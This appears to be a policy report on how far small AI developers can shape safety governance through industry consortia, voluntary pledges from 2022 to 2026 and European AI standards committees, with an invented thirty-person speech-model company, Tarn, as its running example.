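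MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, sets its fees by company size. Its *Get Involved* page lists annual fees of $90,000 for companies with 500 or more employees and $18,000 for those with 10 to 499, plus the same amount again on joining. Companies in both groups have voting rights, which let them stand and vote in board elections, according to MLCommons' *Join Our Community*. Tarn could therefore in principle win a board seat while paying a fifth of what Google pays.

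A company with nine or fewer employees can join the consortium for free if the board approves. It can take part in every working group, but only as an observer. A member with ten employees would have a vote and pay $36,000 in its first year. The working group on the consortium's AI safety benchmark is open to non-members.

| Body | Members | Yearly fee for Tarn | Yearly fee for a very large company | Board seats |
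|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 6 | Could not join | Unpublished; about $500,000 if split evenly | One per member |
| Agentic AI Foundation | 305 | $5,000–$10,000 | $75,000–$370,000, depending on level | One for each of eight Platinum members; Gold members elect a shared seat |
| MLCommons | More than 125 | $18,000, plus $18,000 on joining | $90,000, plus $90,000 on joining | Elected by voting members |

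These fees are small compared with the cost of half an expert's time, which at $120,000 a year is more than six times what Tarn would pay MLCommons in an ordinary year.

Membership levels are a poor guide to how many small firms take part. The Agentic AI Foundation's new Silver members in October 2026 included Dell and SoftBank as well as Deepgram, a speech-recognition company and so a real counterpart to Tarn.

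Partnership on AI calls itself a non-profit and "not a trade group". Its *Public Policy* lists a policy steering committee of 21 people. Some work for Microsoft, Apple, IBM and Hugging Face, and others for banks, universities, the BBC and civil-society groups. This is a much broader mix than the Forum's board, but very few members come from young companies that build models, so the committee may have hardly anyone who knows what a new rule would cost a thirty-person developer.

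The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023, included more small firms. Its roughly fifty founding members included start-ups such as Stability AI and Together AI, as well as universities. In February 2024 the US government's AI Safety Institute opened a consortium with more than 200 members, from large developers to universities and non-profits, and the Frontier Model Forum joined as a founding member. A body that depends on a government can admit members quickly, but the next government can change its purpose. In June 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus more towards security and competitiveness.

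An older body offers a middle way between the Forum and these large memberships. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017. Its members share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos so each can find copies on its own service. A small platform could use the shared database without the staff to build one, but the founding companies controlled the board. Small firms therefore got the protection early but had little influence over what went into the database. A company like Tarn might benefit more from a similar arrangement for sharing information about jailbreaks than from a vote.

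### Arguments for a small membership

The best argument for keeping a body small is secrecy. A collection of working jailbreaks is useful to both defenders and attackers, and each new member could leak it. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 6% with six members and 70% with 120. The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar reason for holding back some of its public work. Its *AI-Cyber Workstream* says that experts review everything on AI and cyber threats before publication because of the security risks.

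Members also need to have a problem in common. A developer whose model can't help anyone make a weapon has little to report about preventing such misuse, so its engineers might mostly listen at meetings. Competition law limits what competitors may tell one another, and a small group can more easily agree on what they may lawfully share.

Speed is a weaker argument, at least on the Forum's record. OpenAI's vice president said at the launch that the Forum was "well-positioned to act quickly", but its members took twenty months to sign their information-sharing agreement. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced in July 2026, already had more than 120 members when it proposed an incident-reporting scheme a week after forming. The comparison is a bit unfair, because publishing a proposal is much easier than getting competitors to sign a contract.

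The Alliance's scheme suggests that an industry body can keep information confidential without keeping its membership small. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), organisations would report incidents through a confidential channel. The Alliance would analyse the reports, notify those affected and warn members about recurring failures. A small firm could then learn that a type of attack was spreading without seeing the details of every case. The scheme would still need a trustworthy intermediary, and it is less useful for jailbreaks, where a developer may need the exact prompt to fix the fault.

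An industry body with many members may still leave the drafting to a few of them. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the work on the Alliance's proposal. The other hundred-odd members could comment on GitHub, as could anyone else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop the most capable models, had still not joined and were missing from the discussion.

The need for secrecy also doesn't justify excluding small developers from work on documents that the Forum plans to publish. The Forum already invites outside biosafety experts to working-group meetings about every two months, and their discussions helped shape three of its briefs. It could invite engineers from small developers to similar meetings on testing or security without showing them any jailbreaks.

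This matters because the Forum's views also reach governments. It says it doesn't lobby, but it had answered five US government requests for comment by July 2026, and Meserole gave evidence to Congress that June (Meserole, 2026). In one brief, the Forum described an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's biological capabilities call for stronger safeguards. The Forum has only six members, so this is at most a consensus of the largest developers. They may well have the threshold right, since they have tested the most capable models, but a regulator reading the phrase could assume that smaller companies had agreed to it.

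Membership rules could matter more if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic launch their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They want to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Bill Gates, among others, has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

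The model for the plan is FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and its board reserves seats for small firms, which elect their own representatives. The three companies have not said publicly whether they would copy the reserved seats. If hospitals required audits by auditors certified by the new authority, Tarn would have to meet the authority's standards even if it could not join.

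## Who writes the text: joint statements and company pledges from 2022 to 2026

Companies can help write shared norms without joining an industry body, through joint statements and pledges, which have no admission criteria or fees. In June 2022, two small developers helped write one of the first such texts on language models. In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sent a draft to other executives before a White House lunch. Six companies signed it, and none was a small developer.

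### Three companies write together

Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published joint recommendations six months before ChatGPT appeared. All three sold access to language models that ran on their own servers. OpenAI was the largest, while Cohere, from Canada, and AI21 Labs, from Israel, were start-ups with far less money.

OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) groups the recommendations under three headings. To prevent misuse, a developer should publish rules that forbid harms such as spam and fraud, and enforce them with, for example, content filters, limits on how many requests a customer can send, or a check of each customer's application before launch. To reduce unintended harm, it should evaluate its models, try to remove bias from the training data and document known weaknesses, such as a tendency to write insecure code. Under the third heading, which covers dealings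 with other people, it should build teams with varied backgrounds, publish what it learns about safety and misuse, and give the workers who review a model's output decent conditions, for instance by letting them opt out of a task.

A company of thirty people could follow most of the recommendations. Tarn, the invented speech-model company, might write its usage rules and cap its customers' requests within a week. A proper evaluation for bias would take longer, but the recommendations don't specify how thorough it has to be. They also set no deadlines and require no outside auditor. With such loose wording, it would be hard to show that a company had broken the rules. The wording may partly reflect who drafted it. The three companies involved expected to follow the text themselves, and two of them had start-up budgets, so they had little reason to include rules that would require a large compliance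 department.

Cohere and AI21 Labs were present at the drafting and had something close to a vote, because either could have withheld its name over a sentence it disliked. The other two companies could have gone ahead without it, but their statement would have carried less weight. The text doesn't show who wrote which part, so OpenAI may still have done most of the drafting. Its copy of the statement gives an OpenAI address for other developers who want to take part.

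Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and two researchers supplied supportive quotations without promising to follow the recommendations. One of the researchers, Percy Liang of Stanford University, praised the three companies that published the recommendations for taking a first step, but wanted more people from academia, industry and civil society to help with the detailed principles. He added that "the legitimacy of the process" mattered as well as the result.

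The three companies called their recommendations preliminary and expected to revise them with a wider group. Thirteen months later, OpenAI and the three developers that had endorsed the 2022 text founded the Frontier Model Forum without Cohere and AI21 Labs, which had helped write that text. This need not have been a snub, because the Forum was meant for developers of the most capable models, but it left both start-ups out of the permanent body that the largest developers were setting up.

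### The White House commitments: one text for sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the White House secured its 2023 commitments in three rounds. Seven companies signed in July 2023, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI in September, and Apple in July 2024. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, four of the sixteen were AI start-ups: Cohere, Scale AI, Stability AI and Inflection, which was one of the original seven.

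All sixteen companies accepted essentially the same eight commitments, so the September signers agreed to a text that was already public and accepted by seven others. Cohere, a co-author in 2022, now seems only to have been invited to sign, which is the weakest degree of inclusion. Officials may have listened to it in private, but the commitments hardly changed.

What did change was the definition of the models they covered. In July, the promises applied to models more powerful than the current industry frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. In September, they applied to models more powerful than the best one that the signing company had already produced. If s(m) is the power of a new model m, F is the power of the best model on the market and C that of the company's own best model, then the commitments covered m

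- in the July version, if s(m) > F;
- in the September version, if s(m) > C.

Suppose the best model on the market scores 100 on some scale, and a small developer's best model scores 60. If the developer releases a model that scores 70, the September wording covers it but the July wording doesn't. For the company that owns the best model, both thresholds are 100, so the two versions have the same effect. The change mattered only to companies behind the frontier, including all the small ones.

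The change made sense because, under the July wording, a company well behind the leaders could have signed and then released models for years without any of the promises applying. But under the September wording, a small developer that signs also commits to outside testing for a major release, even if that model is far less capable than ones already on sale.

When every company signs the same text, some can also end up making promises that make little sense for them. Some of the sixteen companies hardly develop models, yet they promised to protect model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues recommend that pledges set different obligations for each company, or for each role in the supply chain. The White House did this in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different tasks because they run different kinds of platform. Such a pledge could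 require Tarn to guard the weights of its speech model but exempt a firm that only builds on another company's model from any obligation about weights.

### How well the signers of 2023 kept their promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, each using a phrase from the text. One is whether a company offers bounties or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses in its models. The researchers searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found evidence. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the team settled the rest by discussion.

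The average company scored 53%. The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September signers 45%. The individual scores are poor evidence that latecomers or small companies take their promises less seriously. The next table groups the sixteen companies by type and Frontier Model Forum membership. The group averages come from adding up the points in the study.

| Group | Companies and scores | Average |
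|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories in the Forum | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80% | 82% |
| Large technology companies in the Forum | Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67% | 71% |
| Established companies outside the Forum | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Adobe 37%, Apple 13% | 42% |
| AI start-ups outside the Forum | Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Inflection 37%, Stability AI 37% | 39% |

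(The paper also gives lower figures for Palantir and Scale AI in one passage, but the figures here are the ones that fit its overall averages.)

Late signing is unlikely to explain much of the gap. The two main groups signed only about two months apart, and both had more than fifteen months to publish something before the cut-off. Apple, which had only five months, is an exception. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' business practices suited the commitments better in the first place. That would make sense if the White House had started with companies that already tested their models and wrote about the tests.

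The scores match Forum membership at least as closely as they match signing date. The July signers were the six companies that made up the Forum by the end of 2024, plus Inflection. The six averaged 74%, while Inflection scored the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which signed later. The six may have scored well because they signed early, because they worked together in the Forum, or because they had leading models and staff to document them. Sixteen companies are too few to determine which explanation is right.

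A small part of the Forum members' lead comes from the scoring method. Companies earn a point on one indicator for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, and most of those that earned it did so by being in the Forum. Without that indicator, the gap between members and the other companies would shrink from 34 percentage points to 32.

Size doesn't predict the scores well either. Within the Forum, the two young laboratories scored higher than four of the largest companies in the world. Outside it, the start-ups scored only 3 points lower than the established companies. Without Apple, which lowers the established companies' average, the difference would be 8 points, or two to three indicators out of thirty. A difference of that size could easily be chance in groups this small.

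A lack of money does not explain some of the lowest marks. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce could all afford a generous bounty programme, but they got no points for encouraging outsiders to report faults, the same score as Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI.

The bigger problem is that the scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments requires public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing any evidence. If Tarn's engineers tested a model thoroughly but had no time to write it up, Tarn would get no points for testing. This probably makes small firms look worse than they are. Cohere did well on the commitment that requires public reporting, scoring 71%, the same as OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, although the researchers found no published safety evaluations from Cohere.

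The scoring also helps firms with narrow products. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio because they didn't make any. Those marks are worth four of the thirty points, which is a lot for a company that scored eleven.

The study also can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023. Wang and colleagues propose that companies report what they have done on each commitment, for example six months after signing. This would add a fixed cost for a small company, but a short standard form might still be a fairer way to assess the company than searching through whatever it happened to publish.

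### Seoul: each company writes its own rules

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 attracted a more international group. Wang and colleagues list the first sixteen signatories, which were of very different sizes:

- large technology companies: Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Samsung Electronics;
- well-funded laboratories: Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI;
- organisations from Abu Dhabi: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute;
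- smaller model developers: Cohere, Inflection, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.

The British and South Korean governments published the text, but much of the drafting came afterwards, because each signatory promised to publish its own safety framework. This gave Mistral AI more control over its framework than it would have had on a committee, since it could decide which tests to run and how to describe them without Google having a vote.

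A small developer is at a disadvantage because it has to write the whole document. If three experts at $240,000 a year each spend two months on it, the document costs $120,000, whether the company is Mistral AI or Microsoft. The obvious way to save money is to copy someone else's framework.

The Frontier Model Forum's free technical reports make that easier by explaining how to put such frameworks into practice. But the Forum wrote them in consultation with its six members, all of which signed at Seoul. Cohere and Mistral AI thus made the same promise as Google but had less say over the guidance on how to keep it.

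The Seoul promise is easier to check than most of the 2023 promises, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. The list of signatories doesn't show which companies have kept the promise, or whether the smaller ones are behind. Even a count of published frameworks could mislead, because a two-page statement of intentions would count the same as fifty pages of tests and thresholds.

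Nine of the Seoul signatories had also made the White House commitments, and their scores on those are weak evidence of how they would do on the Seoul commitments. Inflection and Cohere scored lowest of the nine, so the smaller signatories may lag on the Seoul commitments too. The evidence is weak because the scores have all the problems described above and concern different promises. Mistral AI and Zhipu have no White House scores.

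### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence grew out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, as first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September. Huang gathered support among the guests. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) cites two people familiar with the meeting who said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. The process took about a week from the dinner to the signatures.

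A small developer would have needed to hear about the draft within that week, and probably to know someone on the guest list. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports 31 confirmed guests, including officials. The executives it names came from chipmakers such as AMD and Broadcom, software companies such as ServiceNow and Palantir, investment firms, and the largest AI developers. None ran a small developer of general-purpose models.

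It is unknown whether Zuckerberg or the White House consulted one in some other way, or whether further companies may sign. Zuckerberg told reporters that he wanted "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which suggests that he would welcome more names, though those companies would be invited to sign a finished text.

Six companies signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

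The following table shows what part some of the companies had in each of the four texts. A dash means the company had no known part, and the Seoul column covers only the first sixteen signatories.

| Company | Recommendations, 2022 | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Co-wrote | Signed in July | Signed | Signed |
| Cohere | Co-wrote | Signed in September | Signed | – |
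| AI21 Labs | Co-wrote | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | Endorsed | Signed in July | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Endorsed | Signed in July | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Endorsed | Signed in July | Signed | Attended, didn't sign |
| Meta | – | Signed in July | Signed | Drafted and signed |
| Nvidia | – | Signed in September | – | Helped shape and signed |
| Inflection | – | Signed in July | Signed | – |
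| Mistral AI | – | – | Signed | – |

Cohere was first a co-author, then a signatory, and then absent from the list. This doesn't prove that anyone excluded it. The accord concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, and the leaders of 2026 spend far more on those than Cohere can. The four texts also differ in purpose, so the table shows that who took part changed, but not why.

### What the accord asks for

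Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories promised. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

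This structure suits a big company, which may already have most of it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories were already taking some of the measures or had already promised them. A young company would find the structure harder to set up. An internal team of three would take up 7% of the 43 staff at Discovery Loop, the well-funded start-up. Early-stage boards often consist mainly of founders and investors, so the company might also have to recruit new directors before it could form an independent committee.

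None of this binds companies that didn't sign, and the six that did face no penalty for breaking their promises. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce them. Trump defended self-policing partly by saying that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. This is the argument from expertise again, and it is somewhat at odds with the promise to hire outside auditors.

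Two other provisions could matter more to small firms in the long run. The six companies will meet regularly to set common safety standards and agree on good practice, and under the accord its measures could later become laws or regulations. If both happen, the six could spend months defining a good audit or monitoring system, and lawmakers could then start from their definition. A developer like Cohere could still comment on the bill, but by then it would be arguing against established practice.

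Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", as Basu reported, and so did Zuckerberg. Others doubted that the companies should be writing it at all. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it was crucial to ensure the leading laboratories' intentions matched the public's interests. Bringing in more small developers would not settle that objection, because they are companies too and might well have asked for weaker rules.

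### The deadlines of December 2026

The accord had no timetable until 3 December 2026, when the administration's AI task force met with the signatories. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names the same six companies as taking part in the meeting. The Next Web's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists what they agreed to do:

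| Deadline | What each company does |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Forms an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hires an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announces a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Has minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

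That gave the companies four weeks to find an auditor. A firm with a large legal department could just manage this, particularly if it already works with outside evaluators. Tarn would probably still be comparing quotes at the deadline. If only a few auditors can do this kind of work, demand from six rich companies in the same month could also raise the price for everyone else.

The January standards are "internal", so each company seems free to write its own. That could produce six different standards, at least until the companies' regular meetings bring them closer together. A small developer wanting to follow the accord voluntarily would need to see these standards first. But the companies committed to announcing only one of the five items, the plan for technical controls, so the most useful documents may stay private.

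### A proposed limit on capability

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This proposal is much more ambitious than audits, and whether competitors may lawfully make such an agreement is a separate question.

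A limit needs a yardstick, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage piece by piece (the pieces are called tokens) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity that developers agree not to go below until they have shown that their safeguards are good enough.

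Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Kaplan also argued that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, because this could make a model much better at hard tasks without making it much better at predicting text.

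Companies have not yet agreed on a text, so nobody has been left off a list of signatories. But choosing the yardstick is already part of drafting one, and the two companies in this exchange have some of the best-funded laboratories in the world. A small developer can publish an opinion about the yardstick, but it has no frontier models of its own to produce figures like those that made Kaplan's reply hard to ignore.

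A low enough limit on perplexity would not affect small developers at first, because their models would be far from it. But they could still have trouble measuring how far, because perplexity depends on the text the model has to predict. OpenAI used its own code to measure the record it published in November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). If a shared limit relied on a private text like that, other developers would have to ask OpenAI how close they were to the limit.

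## Who has a vote: technical standards committees

Technical standards have a voting procedure, which pledges and joint statements rarely do. In the European committee that writes standards for AI, national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR have votes, but companies don't. A company therefore has to influence how one or more of these bodies vote.

The committee's main job is to spell out the EU AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, employment and critical infrastructure. For example, the Act requires risk management but gives little detail on how to do it. General-purpose models have a code of practice instead.

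Suppose Tarn, the invented thirty-person company, has its only office in Germany and its hospital software counts as high-risk. The table shows what Tarn could do at each step. The costs are rough estimates based on the same expert as before, at $240,000 a year, or about $120 an hour.

| Step | Who decides | What Tarn can do | Rough cost to Tarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission | Give its views to Small Business Standards, which the Commission consults | A few hours' work |
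| Drafting | Experts in a working group, by consensus | Send its engineer, through DIN | $120,000 a year at half-time, plus travel |
| National position | DIN's committee on AI | Join and argue its case | $30,000 a year at five hours a week, plus any fee |
| Public enquiry | National bodies, which vote and pass on comments | Comment, even without joining DIN | $9,600 for two weeks' work |
| Formal vote | National bodies | Persuade DIN's committee | Part of the five hours a week |
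| Review | European Commission | Nothing formal | – |

### The request

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national bodies, to write standards for AI. It replaced this request in 2025 with one that matched the final Act. It did not ask ETSI, the third European standards organisation. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes this to US and Chinese companies having come to dominate ETSI.

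Small Business Standards, an EU-funded organisation, represents small firms at this stage. It is one of four bodies that the European Commission consults before it sends a request. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on how they have helped SMEs and others take part.

### Who writes the draft

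CEN and CENELEC set up their AI committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in 2021. It has more than 200 experts, and its five working groups draft the standards. National bodies appoint the experts, but in a working group they speak only for themselves and their employers.

Few committee members do much writing. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. This could help Tarn, because a good engineer has a lot of influence as one of five writers.

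But it takes a long time to get that far. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process. Half of an engineer's time over 18 months would cost Tarn $180,000. Another interviewee said that Big Tech pays people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five.

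Working groups decide by consensus, which gives a company with many experts a further advantage. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about seeing people from seven countries give very similar opinions, before realising that "they all have the same line manager". Participants in JTC 21 meetings hear only a speaker's name and country, so seven colleagues can look like seven separate interests. Opposition from seven countries is harder to dismiss as unimportant than an objection from Tarn's engineer alone.

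### How a multinational joins several delegations

Each national body has a "mirror committee", which discusses JTC 21's drafts and agrees on the country's position. A company can join the mirror committee in every country where it has a branch, so a multinational with ten European branches can join ten, while Tarn can join only the German one. The membership fees hardly matter to a multinational. Some insiders also suggested to Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office.

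Few national bodies publish the membership of their committees, and those that do have many members from industry and few from civil society. Industry makes up more than half of the French committee, with several people each from Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM, while civil society makes up 4%. Britain, which still takes part in European standards work despite Brexit, has a committee of 89 members, 2 of them from civil society. The Dutch committee has 52 listed members, 30 of them from industry, and includes more branches of Philips than civil-society organisations.

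Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, according to the same investigation. A head of delegation has to present the position that the mirror committee agreed on, and breaking that rule would be a serious matter. But as one JTC 21 expert put it, "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object." People who have time for this role also usually have time to shape the position beforehand.

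Corporate Europe Observatory spoke to only a little over ten people, several of them anonymous, and it has long campaigned against corporate influence. But some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also described large companies placing experts in several national committees, so the practice seems real. Neither source shows how often it changes a standard.

### The public enquiry and the vote

When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to comments from anyone in a member country, including people who don't belong to the national body, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. One recent enquiry ran for twelve weeks, but some countries stop taking comments before the overall deadline. Commenting is the cheapest way for a firm like Tarn to take part, and probably the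 most likely.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC made commenting at the enquiry less useful. National bodies normally vote twice, once at the enquiry and again in a Formal Vote on the final text. Now a draft approved at the enquiry can be published without the Formal Vote. In that case, CEN and CENELEC (2025) say, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Tarn could spend two weeks explaining why a test is unworkable for a company of thirty people and still have to run it until the next version came out.

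A large company in the working group loses much less, because its experts can change the text before the enquiry begins. Under the same package of measures, JTC 21 was also asked to form small groups of "already active experts" to finish the six most delayed drafts. This leaves out newcomers. The working groups then see the drafts for final comments. ETUC reported that some experts objected to the decisions, and the committee's chair prepared a plan that took their concerns into account.

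CEN and CENELEC call skipping the vote exceptional and temporary, and they had good reason to hurry. The standards were originally due in April 2025, and the Commission's second request moved the deadline to August 2026, according to slides held by the Council of the EU. The Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

Wider participation can add to the delay. Roberts and Ziosi heard that people who could not attend regularly would join a discussion and reopen points the group had nearly agreed on. A small firm that can spare its engineer for only one meeting in four is likely to do this. Other members may find the engineer a nuisance, even if the objection is right.

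### The Commission's review

The European Commission has no vote, but it decides whether a finished standard has legal effect. It checks the text against the AI Act and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company can rely on the standard to show that it complies with the Act only after this citation. National governments and the European Parliament can still object afterwards.

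Seven Commission officials have also registered as observers of the drafting, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. By November 2025 the Commission planned to assess each requested standard before it went to public enquiry. Early checks could save small firms from preparing for a text that the Commission later rejects.

One of the Commission's criteria could help small firms directly. It says that a standard's requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the maker's competence or resources. Under this rule, a standard should not require Tarn to employ a testing team of twenty. But the rule would not obviously exclude a test that takes twenty people to run.

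### Where the European standards stand

JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026 and was still working on 35, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Many of the 18 are guidance or European versions of international standards. The most important new one for the AI Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its systems meet the requirements.

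EN 18286 was the first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry, which closed in January 2026. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, lists a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June. So the standard seems to have had the second vote after all, and the committee had almost five months between the two closing dates to deal with comments.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which calls it harmonised. The catalogue had listed it as "Not Harmonized" around the time of the vote. Citation in the Official Journal matters more than the label, and it is unclear whether the European Commission has cited the standard yet. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that its final review starts only after publication.

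The other main standards are further behind. CEN and CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to public enquiry only in May 2026, and the Luxembourg list still showed it as under development in July. Companies that want to rely on the full set will have to wait, and Tarn, which has no lawyers to make its case without the standards, might have to delay its launch.

### The international committee

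Some European standards begin at the international level. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Its 45 participating countries have one vote each, and another 25 countries observe.

Tarn has only one office, so it could influence at most one of the 45 votes, or about 2%. A company with people on ten national committees can influence ten votes, or 22%. It doesn't control those votes, because each committee has other members, but Tarn has no influence over nine of the ten.

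The bodies that represent weaker groups in Europe have no automatic right to attend SC 42. A former participant from the consumer organisation BEUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that these bodies would have to double their resources to take part in both committees. Large companies are much better placed to take part. At the start of 2025, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and people from Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups.

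SC 42's texts matter in Europe because JTC 21 often starts from them. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's reading of JTC 21's progress chart, more than a third of the standards the committee was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. Seven of the international standards had a named editor, and in six cases the editor worked for a company. Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, and starting from international texts adds an earlier drafting stage from which small firms are likely to be absent.

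### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best-documented dispute of this kind is over SC 42's management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. According to an expert active in both committees, US interests and large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the item.

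Experts in JTC 21 found that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. The two also use "risk" differently. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) points out that in 42001 it means risk to the organisation. In the Act, it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

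Suppose Tarn's software mishears the names of drugs when patients have a strong accent. The error might cost Tarn little, because those patients are few and Tarn's contract limits its liability. If Tarn considered only the risk to itself, it could reasonably leave the fault alone. Under the Act, it would have to consider what happens to a patient who gets the wrong drug.

The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement. JTC 21 then reviewed the international text line by line, kept what matched the requirement and wrote the rest of what became EN 18286 itself. The argument over whether to use 42001 delayed the start of this work by more than a year. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies wanted the delay, but a company that sells in many countries also has an ordinary reason to want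 one standard for all of them.

Whatever their motives, the companies did not get what they wanted. This is evidence that experts outside the largest companies, with the Commission's support, can stop a text that doesn't fit. It is weaker evidence about small firms, because the objection concerned people's rights and the wording of the Act, and nobody in the published accounts argued that 42001 would cost a small company too much.

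JTC 21 also agreed to a separate enquiry ballot on adopting 42001 as an ordinary European standard, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026. The standard would not cover all of the Act's quality requirements. If hospitals started to ask for a 42001 certificate as well, Tarn would have to maintain two overlapping sets of paperwork. SC 42 is working on a handbook to help SMEs apply 42001, which should make the standard easier to follow but won't change its requirements.

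### Why some of the largest AI developers are absent

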